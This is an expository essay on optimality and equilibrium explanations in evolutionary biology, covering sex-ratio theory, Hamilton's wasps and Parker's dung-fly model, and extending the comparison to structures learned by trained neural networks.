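# Optimality and equilibrium explanations, from evolutionary biology to trained neural networks

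## What it means to explain a structure by what it is best for

An optimality explanation accounts for a feature of a system by showing that the feature solves a problem better than the available alternatives. Evolutionary biologists explain many traits of animals and plants this way, and economists use the same mathematics for firms and markets. Some researchers now apply similar arguments to artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from data. These researchers try to show that a structure inside a trained network is the one that best serves the training goal.

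For example, many animal species produce about as many males as females, even though one male can often father the young of several females. Biologists explain that whenever one sex becomes scarce, parents who produce more of it tend to have more grandchildren, so selection pushes the ratio back towards one to one. Another example is a very small neural network that has to pass two numbers through a channel that holds only one, then reproduce both at the far end. The network could keep one number and drop the other, but under some conditions it learns to keep both, using positive values in the channel for the first and negative values for the second. The proposed explanation is that this arrangement minimizes the average error when the two inputs are seldom active together.

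The first answer omits the X and Y chromosomes, which determine the sex of each individual mammal, and the second omits every step of the training. The question is whether an answer with such gaps explains the structure or only predicts it.

### Three meanings of "why"

Someone who asks why a thing has a certain structure may want to know how the structure works now, how it came about, or what it is good for. Biologists learned to distinguish these questions after long quarrels. Mayr (1961), an evolutionary biologist, illustrated the distinction by asking why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started its journey south on the night of 25 August.

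Mayr gave four explanations for why a warbler migrated from New Hampshire, and he held all of them legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve there in winter. It inherited a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain cues, unlike the screech owl nesting next to it. The shortening days had made it ready to migrate, and on the day it left, a mass of cold air arrived with northerly winds. Mayr called the day length and the cold front proximate causes, which act on an individual during its life. He called the winter food shortage and the genetic constitution ultimate causes, which have a history and which natural selection built into the species over thousands of generations.

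Mayr thought many arguments about "the" cause of something in biology arise because one side is talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones. He quoted the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who objected to earlier writers' explanation that a tadpole's legs grow as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb pointed out that Gudernatsch could make the legs grow at any time by feeding thyroid gland to tadpoles far too young to leave the water. On Mayr's view, this did not refute the earlier writers, because thyroid gland is a proximate cause of leg growth and adaptation to land is an ultimate one.

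Mayr also noticed that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", and he said that evolutionists mean the historical "how come?". A bird can act purposefully because it carries an inherited program, but a historical process cannot. His term "ultimate" still covered both the past process and the present advantage. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated them two years later. He asked four questions about any behaviour. Verhulst and Bolhuis (2010) trace three of them, causation, survival value and evolution, to the biologist Julian Huxley. Tinbergen added ontogeny, the development of the individual. For the warbler, causation covers the day length and the cold front. Ontogeny covers how a nestling grows into a bird that responds to them, and evolution covers the ancestral steps by which the species came to migrate. Survival value is what a migrating bird gains over one that stays.

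*Mayr and Tinbergen* (2020) argues that classing the first two as "proximate" and the other two as "ultimate" is a common misreading. Development is hard to classify this way. *More on how and why* (Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues, 2012) accepts that Mayr's distinction still has explanatory value, but blames it for a widespread belief that development has no bearing on evolutionary questions. This matters for neural networks too, because training can resemble evolution in some respects and development in others.

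### The parts of an optimality model

An optimality model first addresses a trait's survival value. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, describes the parts of such a model. The modeller lists the possible variants of the trait (the strategy set) and chooses a quantity to maximise or minimise (the currency). In biology the ideal currency is fitness, roughly an organism's success in leaving descendants, but modellers often use something easier to measure, such as energy gained per hour. An equation then links each strategy to its payoff. Constraints and trade-offs enter through that equation or through the limits of the strategy set. Rice compares these trade-offs to those in bridge design, where a wider bridge is heavier and costs more, so no design can be best in every respect.

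Crows on the Pacific coast of Canada provide a simple example. They feed on whelks, a kind of sea snail, and break the shells by dropping them on rocks. The biologist Reto Zach asked from what height a crow should drop them. The strategy set is the range of possible heights, and the quantity to minimise is the total height a crow must climb for each whelk it opens, which is the height of one drop multiplied by the number of drops needed. At 3 metres or lower, a shell takes so many drops to break that the total is large. It takes about as many drops from 15 metres as from 5, so dropping from 15 metres requires about three times the climbing. In Zach's model, the best height was 5 metres, and the crows' average was 5.2 metres.

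That is a good fit, but Rice argues that showing a strategy to be the best available does not explain why anybody uses it. The modeller also needs reasons to expect the system to reach the best strategy, which Rice calls optimisation assumptions. For a biological trait, these are usually that selection increases the currency and that nothing else, such as random fluctuation in a small population, overrides selection. Modellers often secure these assumptions by idealising, supposing an infinite population, in which chance averages out, and offspring that inherit the trait perfectly.

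An equilibrium explanation adds that the system would reach the outcome from a wide range of starting points and would tend to return there after a disturbance. The explanation therefore doesn't need to include the path the system actually took, because most other paths would have ended in the same place. The philosopher Elliott Sober used the sex ratio as his central example.

The payoff of a strategy can depend on how many others follow it. If most animals in a population feed in one area, for example, a newcomer may do better in another. In such cases, biologists use game theory to look for a stable state, in which no rare alternative can spread. Rice notes that such a state may not maximise the currency. A modeller therefore has to argue separately that the population will settle in a state and that this state is best for the population.

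### When a correct prediction fails to explain

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to show that one could have expected it, given the laws of nature and the starting conditions. If he was right, Zach's crows would need little further discussion. The usual counterexample is a flagpole. When the sun stands at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole on level ground casts a 10-metre shadow, and anyone can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole. One can just as easily derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but the pole is 10 metres tall because somebody built it that way, not because of its shadow. Both derivations are valid and both conclusions are true, so an explanation must need something more.

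Philosophers disagree about what an explanation must provide. Three standards matter here, and Thompson reviews all of them for scientists who work with networks in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*.

The most demanding kind is mechanistic explanation, which names the parts of a system, what they do and how their organisation produces the behaviour. The textbook example is the action potential, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. Channels in the cell membrane open and close, changing the flow of charged atoms through them, and this makes the voltage across the membrane rise and fall. In a strict version of this standard, a mathematical model explains only if its variables correspond to real components and its equations to how those components affect one another. By that standard, Zach's model would not explain how a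 crow picks a height, because nothing in it represents the crow's eyes, muscles or memory.

Interventionism, the view of the philosopher James Woodward, sets a weaker requirement. An explanation must show what an outcome depends on, meaning how it would change if someone changed some factor. Gudernatsch's tadpole experiment meets this requirement. He altered the supply of thyroid and the legs grew early, so leg growth depends on thyroid, whatever the chemistry in between. A barometer's falling needle reliably predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. An optimality model can meet the requirement if changing its constraints would change the trait as the model predicts.

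Other explanations, which some philosophers regard as non-causal, show mathematically that an outcome does not depend on most of the causal detail. Thompson takes an example from Ross, who asked why nerve cells with very different molecular make-up share one pattern of response to an input current, known as Class I excitability. Ross answers that a mathematical transformation reduces the models of all these cells to a single abstract model. The reduction removes the molecular differences, and what remains explains the shared behaviour. Thompson describes a trade-off in which a mechanistic account is more precise about one kind of cell, while an abstract one covers many kinds.

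Philosophers disagree about whether equilibrium explanations are causal. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* reports that Sober took them to be non-causal and that Woodward counts them as causal. Rice argues that many optimality models explain without representing the relevant causes accurately, and that they often explain *because* they leave causes out. On this view, restoring the causal history could make a model a worse explanation or no explanation at all. Philosophers who favour mechanisms reply that a model which misrepresents the causes may be convenient but does not explain anything.

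The two camps are somewhat closer than they sound. Rice also requires the constraints and optimisation assumptions to be accurate, at least to the degree that the question demands. The assumption that selection will carry a population to the optimum is a causal claim, though a very general one. But *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* points out that a causal account of equilibrium explanations must still explain why anyone should prefer them to explanations with more causal detail.

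### Networks and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It does this in layers, using simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer, often called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by its own weights and adds up the products. In most networks, it then applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing any negative result with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

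A layer with 100 units produces 100 activations, so its state is a point in a 100-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curved edge, and in the simplest models each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. The middle layer of the small network from the opening has only one unit, so its space is a line. A line has two opposite directions, and the network uses one for each feature. But if both features appear at once with equal strength, they cancel, and the last layer cannot recover either.

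The designer of a neural network chooses a training objective, or loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. A program then adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss.

The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, which multiplies its input. In this example, the input is 2, the correct output is 6, and the loss is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)². If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss there is −16, so raising *w* will lower the loss. Gradient descent changes *w* by a small fraction of the slope, in the opposite direction. With a fraction of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring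 *w* closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

Real networks can have billions of weights, and training normally starts from random values, called the random initialisation. These values can affect the result. If we replace the single weight above with two weights that act one after the other, any pair whose product is 3 gives zero loss, such as 1 and 3 or 1.5 and 2. The pair that training finds depends on the starting values.

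Researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network. Thompson notes that we know exactly which mathematical function a given network computes, yet people still feel that they do not understand it. That feeling remains even when a network improves prediction. Thompson describes a network trained to classify natural sounds whose internal activations predicted activity in the auditory brain better than a hand-built model based on timing and pitch. Critics of such work complain of "replacing one black box with another", because nobody knows in advance what the learned activations represent. Statisticians would say that the network "explains" more of the variance in the recordings, but Thompson distinguishes this usage from scientific explanation.

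Thompson also distinguishes two kinds of causal question about a network, much like those about the warbler. One is how the units and weights of a trained network interact to recognise a face in a picture, and the other is how training produced a network that can do so. Machine learning research has mostly pursued the second kind, while neuroscience has mostly pursued the first kind about brains. Thompson also wants researchers to specify the scope of each question. For example, "Why do single units come to respond mainly to one class of object?" could be about one network design, all networks trained to classify, or both networks and animal brains, and an answer for one scope may not hold for another.

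### Traits and network structures

These terms let us state the comparison between evolution and training as a specific hypothesis. It matches the parts of a biological optimality model with parts of a network's training as follows.

| In evolutionary biology | In a trained network |
|---|---|
| Trait | Structure in the weights or activations |
| Strategy set: the possible variants | The candidate weight settings under comparison |
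| Fitness, or a currency that stands in for it | The negative of the loss, so that a lower loss counts as higher fitness |
| Constraints on the organism | Limits such as the number of units in a layer |
| Natural selection | Training by gradient descent |
| Equilibrium of the population | Weights at which training settles |

For the small network, the strategy set contains every setting of its weights, and the main constraint is the single unit in the middle. A theorist then tries to prove that, for inputs of a given kind, no setting has a lower loss than the one that places the two features in opposite directions. Such a proof is a loss-optimal derivation, a mathematical argument that a structure minimises the training objective under stated constraints. It plays the same role as Zach's calculation for the crows and has the same gap, since it does not show that anything will arrive at the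 optimum. The explanation also needs an optimisation assumption, that gradient descent reaches the optimum from most random starting points. This is easier to test in networks than in biology, because researchers can train the same network a hundred times from different random weights and count how often the structure appears.

Tinbergen's questions show where the comparison may be weak. Training changes one network step by step, which resembles the development of an individual, yet the table treats it as the counterpart of evolution, even though gradient descent, unlike selection, does not sort among the members of a population. Thompson's classification gives the placement some support, since it counts both natural selection and the training of a network as background processes that set up the conditions for later behaviour. Such a general resemblance is weak evidence, though, and the hypothesis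 needs harder tests. It would be in doubt if training reliably produced one structure when another within the same constraints had a clearly lower loss. It would face a different problem if several structures had equally low loss and the random starting weights determined which one emerged.

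## Why sex ratios are near one to one

In humans, fruit flies and most farm animals, close to half of the young are male. The usual explanation is based on how many grandchildren each parent has, rather than on how fast the population grows. If natural selection favoured the fastest population growth, we would expect fewer males, because a herd with one bull for every ten cows can produce nearly as many calves per cow as a herd with equal numbers of each.

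Biologists generally credit this explanation to Ronald Fisher's 1930 book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, but Sober, in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, finds most of it in earlier work. Darwin argued in 1871 that if males were in excess, some would find no mate, so pairs that produced fewer sons would have more descendants. This argument works only if animals pair off one to one, and Darwin knew that gorillas and baboons do not. He withdrew it in 1874 and left the problem "to the future". Carl Düsing solved much of the problem in 1884 with an algebraic argument that did not need monogamy.

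### Counting grandchildren

Suppose a generation of 20 males and 80 females leaves 400 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 400/20 = 20 offspring each and the females average 400/80 = 5.

The parents of those 100 animals have an average of 20 grandchildren through each son and only 5 through each daughter. A mother with two sons and eight daughters, the same ratio as the population, has 80 grandchildren, while a mother with ten sons has 200. If the tendency to produce sons is heritable, it spreads, and males become more common. The table shows how the advantage of having sons changes as this happens, with the total number of grandchildren held at 400.

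| Males | Females | Grandchildren per son | Grandchildren per daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| 60 | 40 | 6.7 | 10 |

The advantage of sons shrinks as males become less scarce, and disappears at 50 of each. When males outnumber females, daughters bring more grandchildren, and selection favors daughters. In Düsing's general form, *m* males and *f* females leave *N* offspring, so a son gives an average of *N*/*m* grandchildren and a daughter *N*/*f*. The two are equal only when *m* = *f*.

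Düsing saw that the argument depends only on average numbers of offspring. One of the 20 males might father 100 young and several others none, but a parent who cannot predict how many young her son will father can still expect 20 grandchildren from him. The argument therefore holds for gorillas as well as for animals that pair for life.

When males and females are equally common, no mix of sons and daughters gives a mother more grandchildren than any other. If each child has eight offspring on average, a mother of ten has 80 grandchildren whether she has ten sons, ten daughters or five of each. Selection therefore fixes the ratio in the population but not in each family. Half the mothers could produce only sons and the other half only daughters, and the population ratio would still be one to one.

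*What Is Evolutionary Theory?* lists the assumptions of Fisher's argument as random mating and heritable differences among parents in the mix of sons and daughters they produce. The second assumption restricts the argument in mammals. Half of a father's sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, which is enough to produce near equality at conception without selection among parents living today. If parents in a species have no heritable differences in their mix of sons and daughters, selection cannot correct a departure from equality. Fisher's argument might still help explain why such a chromosome system lasted, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

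### Equal spending

Fisher's own contribution was to account for the food, time and energy needed to raise each sex. A mother has limited amounts of these, so if sons are larger or take longer to rear, she gives up more than one daughter for each son.

Let a son cost *a* units of resources and a daughter *b*, up to the age when the young live independently, and let *m* and *f* be the numbers of males and females at that age. One unit spent on sons buys 1/*a* of a son, and so *N*/(*am*) grandchildren. One unit spent on daughters buys *N*/(*bf*). Whenever the first figure is larger, a mother gains by moving resources from daughters to sons, and whenever it is smaller she gains by moving them back. She can gain nothing by moving them only when

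*am* = *bf*.

The left side is the total resources that parents in the population use to raise sons, and the right side is the total they use to raise daughters. Selection therefore equalises these totals. Equal numbers of sons and daughters follow only if each takes the same resources to raise. If a son takes twice as much, the population settles at one male for every two females. With 40 males, 80 females and 400 offspring, a son then gives his parents 10 grandchildren and a daughter gives them 5, so both yield the same number of grandchildren per unit of resources.

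Fisher's principle also bears on a much older puzzle. In 1710 John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, published 82 years of London christening records in which boys outnumbered girls every year. He calculated that if each birth were a fair coin toss, the probability of such a run would be less than (1/2)⁸², and he concluded that God had arranged the excess of boys to replace the men lost to accidents. Nicholas Bernoulli replied that the records were consistent with chance if the probability of a boy was 18/35. Sober points out that Bernoulli's reply concerns what Mayr would call the proximate cause and doesn't explain why the probability should be 18/35.

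Equal parental investment in sons and daughters may explain why slightly more boys than girls are born. Boys die more often than girls before birth and in early childhood, so parents invest less in the average boy born, and the same total investment covers more boys. The equilibrium would be 18 boys to 17 girls if parents invested about 6 per cent less in the average boy than in the average girl. Deaths after independence do not change the equilibrium, because parents have finished investing by then, and if half of the sons die before mating, the surviving half have on average twice as many offspring as they otherwise would.

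### Wasps whose sons compete with each other

Fisher assumed that the young mate at random across a large population. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out what happens when they do not. He considered parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in another insect. The young hatch and mate with each other in this host, and the fertilised females then fly off to find hosts of their own, leaving the males behind.

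If only one mother lays eggs in a host, her sons compete only with one another to fertilise their sisters, which biologists call local mate competition. If one son can fertilise every daughter, a second adds no grandchildren, whereas another daughter adds a whole brood. The mother therefore has the most grandchildren when she produces just enough sons to fertilise all her daughters.

With several founding mothers, a son can also fertilise other mothers' daughters, so sons become worth more. The exact ratio takes a little algebra. Suppose *n* mothers share a host and lay equal numbers of eggs. All but one of them devote a share *r* of their eggs to sons, and the remaining mother devotes a share *s*. Measured against the size of a brood, her success is

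*W* = (1 − *s*) + [*s* / (*s* + (*n* − 1)*r*)] × [(1 − *s*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)].

The first term counts grandchildren through her daughters. The second is her sons' share of the matings multiplied by the number of daughters, from all the mothers, that the males can fertilise. At a stable ratio she gains nothing by shifting *s* slightly away from *r*, so the slope of *W* with respect to *s* must be zero when *s* = *r*. That gives

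(*n* − 1)(1 − *r*) / (*nr*) = 1 + 1/*n*.

The left side is what she gains from slightly more sons, who take matings from the sons of other mothers. On the right is what she loses with slightly fewer daughters: the daughters' own broods, and the share of those broods that her sons would have fathered. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*n* − 1) / 2*n*.

For one mother, *r* is 0, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise the daughters. The predicted share of sons is 25 per cent for two mothers and 40 per cent for five. As *n* grows, *r* approaches one half, so Fisher's result for sons and daughters that take equal resources to raise is the limit of Hamilton's. The formula applies to diploid animals, in which both sexes carry two sets of chromosomes. Male wasps develop from unfertilised eggs and carry only one set, which, with inbreeding, lowers the predicted share of sons somewhat further.

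Sober uses a two-mother example to show that selection pulls in two directions. Each mother lays ten eggs. An "Even" mother produces five sons and five daughters, and a "Biased" mother produces one son and nine daughters. Two Even mothers get 100 grandchildren from their host, a mixed pair gets 140, and two Biased mothers get 180, so a group is more productive the more Biased mothers it has.

Inside a mixed group, however, the Even mother does better. We count each grandchild once through its mother and once through its father. The Even mother has 50 grandchildren through her daughters and, because five of the six males are hers, about 117 through her sons, for a total of 167. The Biased mother has 90 and 23, or 113. Biased mothers still spread when they are rare in a population of Evens, because two Evens sharing a host have only 100 grandchildren each. Rare Even mothers fail in a population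 of Biased ones, where two Biased mothers sharing a host have 180 each.

Neither Even nor Biased is the stable strategy. If the other mothers average 25 per cent sons, they score 150 each, while an Even newcomer scores about 133 and a Biased one about 137. That population is stable, but it produces 150 grandchildren per host when it could produce 180.

In 1966 the biologist George Williams argued that biologists could use sex ratios to decide between group selection and individual selection. He reported that the ratio was close to one in all well-studied sexual animals, and he took this as strong evidence against group selection. Sober notes that the report was wrong even by what biologists knew then. Many insects have strongly female-biased ratios, and Darwin had already listed eight groups of insects in which females outnumbered males.

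For parasitoids, Hamilton's formula predicts something more specific than a general bias towards females. If a wasp can detect how many others are laying in the same host, she should produce a larger share of sons as that number rises: 25 per cent with one companion and 40 per cent with four, before the correction for chromosomes. Sober gives *Nasonia vitripennis* as an example of a wasp that does this, and cites work by Orzack and colleagues (1991) on how closely she follows the formula. The direction of the adjustment supports Hamilton's account of what matters, but showing that he left out nothing important would require a match to the percentages themselves.

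Sober also warns against expecting every inbreeding species to be female-biased. He compares the claim that inbreeding causes female bias to the claim that smoking causes cancer. Some smokers never get cancer, and the test is whether smokers get it more often than otherwise similar nonsmokers. Likewise, female bias should be more common in populations with strong inbreeding than in similar populations without it.

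### Leaving out the history

Fisher's argument does not depend on what the human sex ratio was in the year 1000. In *Equilibrium explanation*, Sober (1983) concluded that the argument is not a causal explanation. A causal explanation, he thought, would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to its present one. Fisher instead showed that the outcome would have occurred "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired".

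Like any equilibrium explanation, this needs many starting points to lead to the same end: populations that start with 20, 45 or 70 per cent males must all move towards equality. If only those that started above 40 per cent did so, the explanation would have to include the fact that ours had started there. Sober treats this as a matter of degree. An equilibrium is global if a population reaches it from any start, and local if it does so only from some. (Later sections include trained networks whose end state depends on their starting weights.)

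Even when an equilibrium is global, some starting points may not lead to it. Pendergraft, in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, discusses a simple model of Sober's with two traits, A and B, each of which has the advantage when it is rare. Selection brings the population to the same mixture from almost any starting point. But if every individual has trait A, selection has no B to favour, and the population stays as it is unless a mutation reintroduces B. An all-male population is a simpler exception because it cannot reproduce.

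Rice's reasons for thinking that a model can explain better without the causal history also apply to Fisher's argument. One is generality, since the past of any one species cannot explain a ratio shared by hundreds of species with different pasts. Another is that even a complete, accurate history of one population would not show that a different history would have led to the same ratio. Rice thinks this is often what we want to know.

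For Rice, the trade-off between sons and daughters explains the sex ratio. He cites a formula from the biologist Eric Charnov in which the equilibrium share of sons is *C*₂/(*C*₁ + *C*₂), where *C*₁ is the amount of resources needed to produce a son and *C*₂ the amount needed to produce a daughter. This restates Fisher's equal-spending rule. If a son takes twice the resources of a daughter, the share is 1/3. Rice agrees that the equilibrium depends on these amounts and would shift if they changed. He denies that this dependence is causal, because a trade-off is not an event or process that comes before the outcome and produces it.

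### Is it a causal explanation after all?

One reply to Sober is that he misidentified the cause of today's sex ratio. Skow (2017) argues in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation* that the exact ratio in the year 1000 is too specific to be the cause, and that the cause is that the ratio was never extreme, meaning never all male or all female. Fisher's argument does not mention this cause either, which Skow explains by distinguishing two kinds of reason.

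Suppose Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it. The window is intact because Joan put out her mitt. Jill's throw is the reason why Joan's catch mattered, but it is not a reason why the window is intact. In the same way, Skow says, Fisher explained why a past without extreme ratios leads to equality now. People accepted this as a good response to the sex-ratio question because nobody would believe the direct answer without it.

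The wasps are a problem for this proposal. Hamilton predicts 25 per cent sons in a population where two mothers share each host and 40 per cent where five do. The cause that Skow names, that the population avoided extreme ratios, is the same in both, so it cannot account for the difference. He could add the number of mothers as a further cause, since his theory allows an event to have several. But then the causes include the structure from which Hamilton derived the ratio, and it is no longer clear that the derivation supplies only reasons of the second kind.

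The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that models must represent causes correctly to explain. His example, as Pendergraft reports, is a ball released on the lip of a basin that comes to rest at the bottom. The explanation works for any point of release on the lip. According to Strevens, it still describes the ball's actual path, but so abstractly that the description fits every other path the ball might have taken. Rice objects that if this limited information about the path explained the outcome, adding more of it should improve the explanation, and in the sex-ratio case it often doesn't.

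Strevens's view fits the wasp case better than that objection suggests. Hamilton's argument leaves out which female laid her eggs where and in which year, but it must include that brothers compete for mates inside the host. Without that competition, the predicted sex ratio returns to one half. So the explanation needs causal detail down to that level, even if it can omit everything below it.

Pendergraft concedes to Sober that an equilibrium explanation need not trace the actual causal process, but he requires it to give some information about the causal factors that influenced whether the outcome occurred. He distinguishes information about where a system started from information about the forces acting on it, which Sober had treated as one. An equilibrium explanation can omit nearly all the information about the starting point, but without any information about the forces, it would amount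 to the claim that the population somehow ends up at one to one, which explains nothing.

Hamilton's explanation easily meets this requirement because it includes the pattern of mating and the inheritance of the mother's strategy, but almost any explanation would meet it. Pendergraft admits that "causal factors" is vague, and he counts a fitness function as a causal law. Rice would accept that the same function belongs in the explanation but deny that it describes causes. Both sides already agree that an explanation must include something besides the starting point, and the requirement adds nothing to that.

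One remaining dispute is whether the mathematics of selection is causal at all. Otsuka (2016), in *A critical review of the statisticalist debate*, describes a group of philosophers who think it is not. They hold that fitter types tend to increase as a matter of arithmetic, whatever makes them fitter. Otsuka replies that some equations of evolution are true by arithmetic, but that the standard ones for predicting change are not. He derives those from the causal assumptions that a parent's genes affect a trait, that the trait affects how many offspring the parent has, and that the offspring inherit the genes. Fisher's argument needs similar assumptions. Arithmetic shows that sons bring more grandchildren when they are scarce, but the sex ratio would stay where it was unless parents who have more sons also passed on the tendency to do so.

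Interventionism, which treats one thing as a cause of another if changing the first would change the second, gives the clearest test of whether Sober's example is causal. Woodward counts it as causal by this standard, and the philosopher Jaakko Kuorikoski defends a similar reading. Today's human sex ratio would have been different if the parental investment needed to raise a son relative to a daughter had changed, but not if the sex ratio in the year 1000 had, so the old ratio is not the relevant cause.

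Rice doubts that anyone could perform this second change cleanly, even in principle. The averages in an optimality model depend on many interacting causes in the living population, so altering one trade-off would disturb much else. This worry is reasonable for the parental investment a human son requires, but much weaker for wasps, because an experimenter can put one, two or five females with a host without changing the rest of their biology. Hamilton's formula gives a different sex ratio for each number of females.

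If a *Nasonia* female in the experiment produces more sons as soon as other mothers join her, she is using an ability that her ancestors evolved, and the result shows a proximate cause of her behaviour. To test whether the number of mothers determines which ratio *evolves*, researchers would have to keep separate populations with different numbers of mothers for many generations, or compare natural populations that have long differed in that number. Either would be a test of cause and effect, just as feeding thyroid to tadpoles was.

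*Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* divides equilibrium explanations into two parts, the features that determine where the equilibrium lies and the features that let the system reach it. A cup of coffee is at room temperature because the office is at that temperature and the cup has stood there for hours. For the wasps, the number of mothers helps to set the equilibrium, while heritable variation and enough generations allow the population to reach it. An experimenter could change any of these. Rice's case holds only for the past, since two wasp populations with the same mating pattern can reach the same ratio from different starting points, and a record of how each one did so would add little to the explanation of why they agree.

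The trade-off between sons and daughters explains less than Rice suggests. One son fewer means one daughter more in Hamilton's wasps just as in Fisher's population, and Rice himself notes that this remains essential when other assumptions change. But because the trade-off is the same in both populations, it cannot explain why one has 25 per cent sons and the other 50. The difference is random mating, which Rice lists among the idealisations that help such models to explain. A modeller can assume random mating in a large, thoroughly mixed population without losing anything, but the assumption gives the wrong answer for wasps that mate where they hatch.

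## How long dung flies mate

While Fisher and Hamilton predicted ratios, the biologist Geoff Parker set out to predict how many minutes yellow dung flies copulate. His model became the standard example of a quantitative optimality model because he measured its parts separately and could then compare its prediction with how long the flies actually copulate.

*Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reviews the work on this species since the 1960s. The flies gather on fresh cattle dung within minutes. Males arrive first and in greater numbers, and seize the females that come to lay eggs. After copulating, usually in the grass, the pair moves to the dung, where the male stays on the female's back and fends off rivals until she has laid. Nearly every female already carries sperm from earlier matings, but the last male fertilises about 80 per cent of the eggs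 on average, because his sperm displace most of what she had stored.

### When to stop

Parker interrupted matings after different lengths of time and found that with each extra minute of copulation, the male fertilized fewer additional eggs than in the minute before. Each extra minute also delays his search for the next female. Rice (2012) reports in *Optimality Explanations* that searching and guarding together took an average of 156 minutes, so a male who copulates for *t* minutes completes a cycle in 156 + *t* minutes.

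Let *g*(*t*) be the share of a female's eggs that the male fertilises after *t* minutes, and let *s* be the time he spends searching and guarding. Because he repeats the cycle many times, the quantity to maximise is his rate of fertilisation,

*R*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*s* + *t*).

At the maximum the slope of *R* is zero, which requires

*g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*s* + *t*).

The left side is the number of eggs one more minute with this female would add, and the right side is the male's average gain per minute over the whole cycle. He should stay while the left side is larger and leave when the two are equal. On a graph of eggs against total time, with the curve starting at 156 minutes, the best time to leave is where a straight line from the origin just touches the curve. Ecologists call this rule the marginal value theorem and also use it to predict when an animal should leave a patch of food.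 If every female carried twice as many eggs, both sides would double and the best copulation time would stay the same. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* notes that the richness of the patches also cancels out for feeding animals.

To get a number we need the curve. Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, use *g*(*t*) = 1 − e⁻ᶜᵗ, where *c* is the proportional rate at which the male transfers sperm, and they put the product *ct* at about 2.2. For an average copulation of 36 minutes, *c* is therefore about 0.061 per minute. With this curve, the condition for the maximum becomes

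*c*(*s* + *t*) = eᶜᵗ − 1.

At 40 minutes the left side is 12.0 and the right side is 10.5, so the male still does better to stay. At 44 minutes they are 12.2 and 13.7, so he has stayed too long. The two sides are equal at about 42 minutes.

Simmons, Parker and Hosken also give a predicted time of 42 minutes and an observed average of around 36. Rice gives 41 predicted and 36 observed. Parker's earliest version was game-theoretic, because the value of a long copulation depends partly on what other males do. This dependence turned out to be weak, and the simpler calculation gives almost the same answer.

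Whether six minutes is a large error depends on how one measures it. The next table uses the same curve to show what a male would gain from other durations.

| Minutes of copulation | Share of eggs fertilised | Clutches fertilised per hour of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 0.240 |
| 30 | 84% | 0.271 |
| 36 | 89% | 0.278 |
| 42 | 92% | 0.280 |
| 60 | 97% | 0.271 |
| 90 | 99.6% | 0.243 |

A male who stops at 36 minutes loses less than 1 per cent of the best possible rate. Selection for the last six minutes would therefore be weak, and a small disadvantage that Parker left out could outweigh it. The model does worse when its error is measured in minutes. For 36 minutes to be the optimum on this curve, searching and guarding would have to take about 95 minutes instead of 156. The curve also puts the last male's share at 89 per cent, while experiments usually find 80 per cent.

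### Small males and a misfit

Predicting a single average is a modest test, since many wrong models could come within six minutes of it. From the 1990s, Parker and his colleagues tried the harder task of predicting how copulation time varies with the size of the male.

Small males copulate for longer than large ones. Simmons and colleagues give two reasons why small males should benefit from this. A small male transfers sperm more slowly, and he needs more time to find and guard a female because larger males can take females from him. In the model, his *c* is lower and his *s* is higher. If we write *x* for *ct*, the condition for the maximum becomes eˣ = 1 + *cs* + *x*, so the best *x* depends only on *cs*. Suppose a small male's *c* is 20 per cent below average and his *s* is 25 per cent above it. Then *cs* and the best *x* are unchanged, but his best copulation time, *x*/*c*, rises from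 42 minutes to about 53.

Charnov and Parker found roughly this pattern. The product *ct* stays near 2.2 whatever the male's size, so a small male who mates last fertilises about as large a share of the eggs as a big one. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* compares a change in *c* to speeding up or slowing down a clock, because if gains come more slowly and the search lengthens in proportion, the whole cycle takes proportionally longer.

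*On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* presents an optimality model in which a male has limited sperm reserves and does as well as he can over a whole day. The model predicts that larger males copulate for longer, but they actually copulate for less time.

Parker's model fitted most males well, but for very small ones it predicted much longer copulations than anyone observed. It assumed that incoming sperm go straight into the female's storage organs and push out an equal amount of older sperm. But microscopic studies of the female's tissues and experiments with isotope-labelled sperm showed that sperm first enter a chamber called the bursa, and that movements of her ducts then carry them into storage. When Parker and Simmons simulated this indirect route using measured values, the predictions came close to the observed times across the full natural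 range of male sizes.

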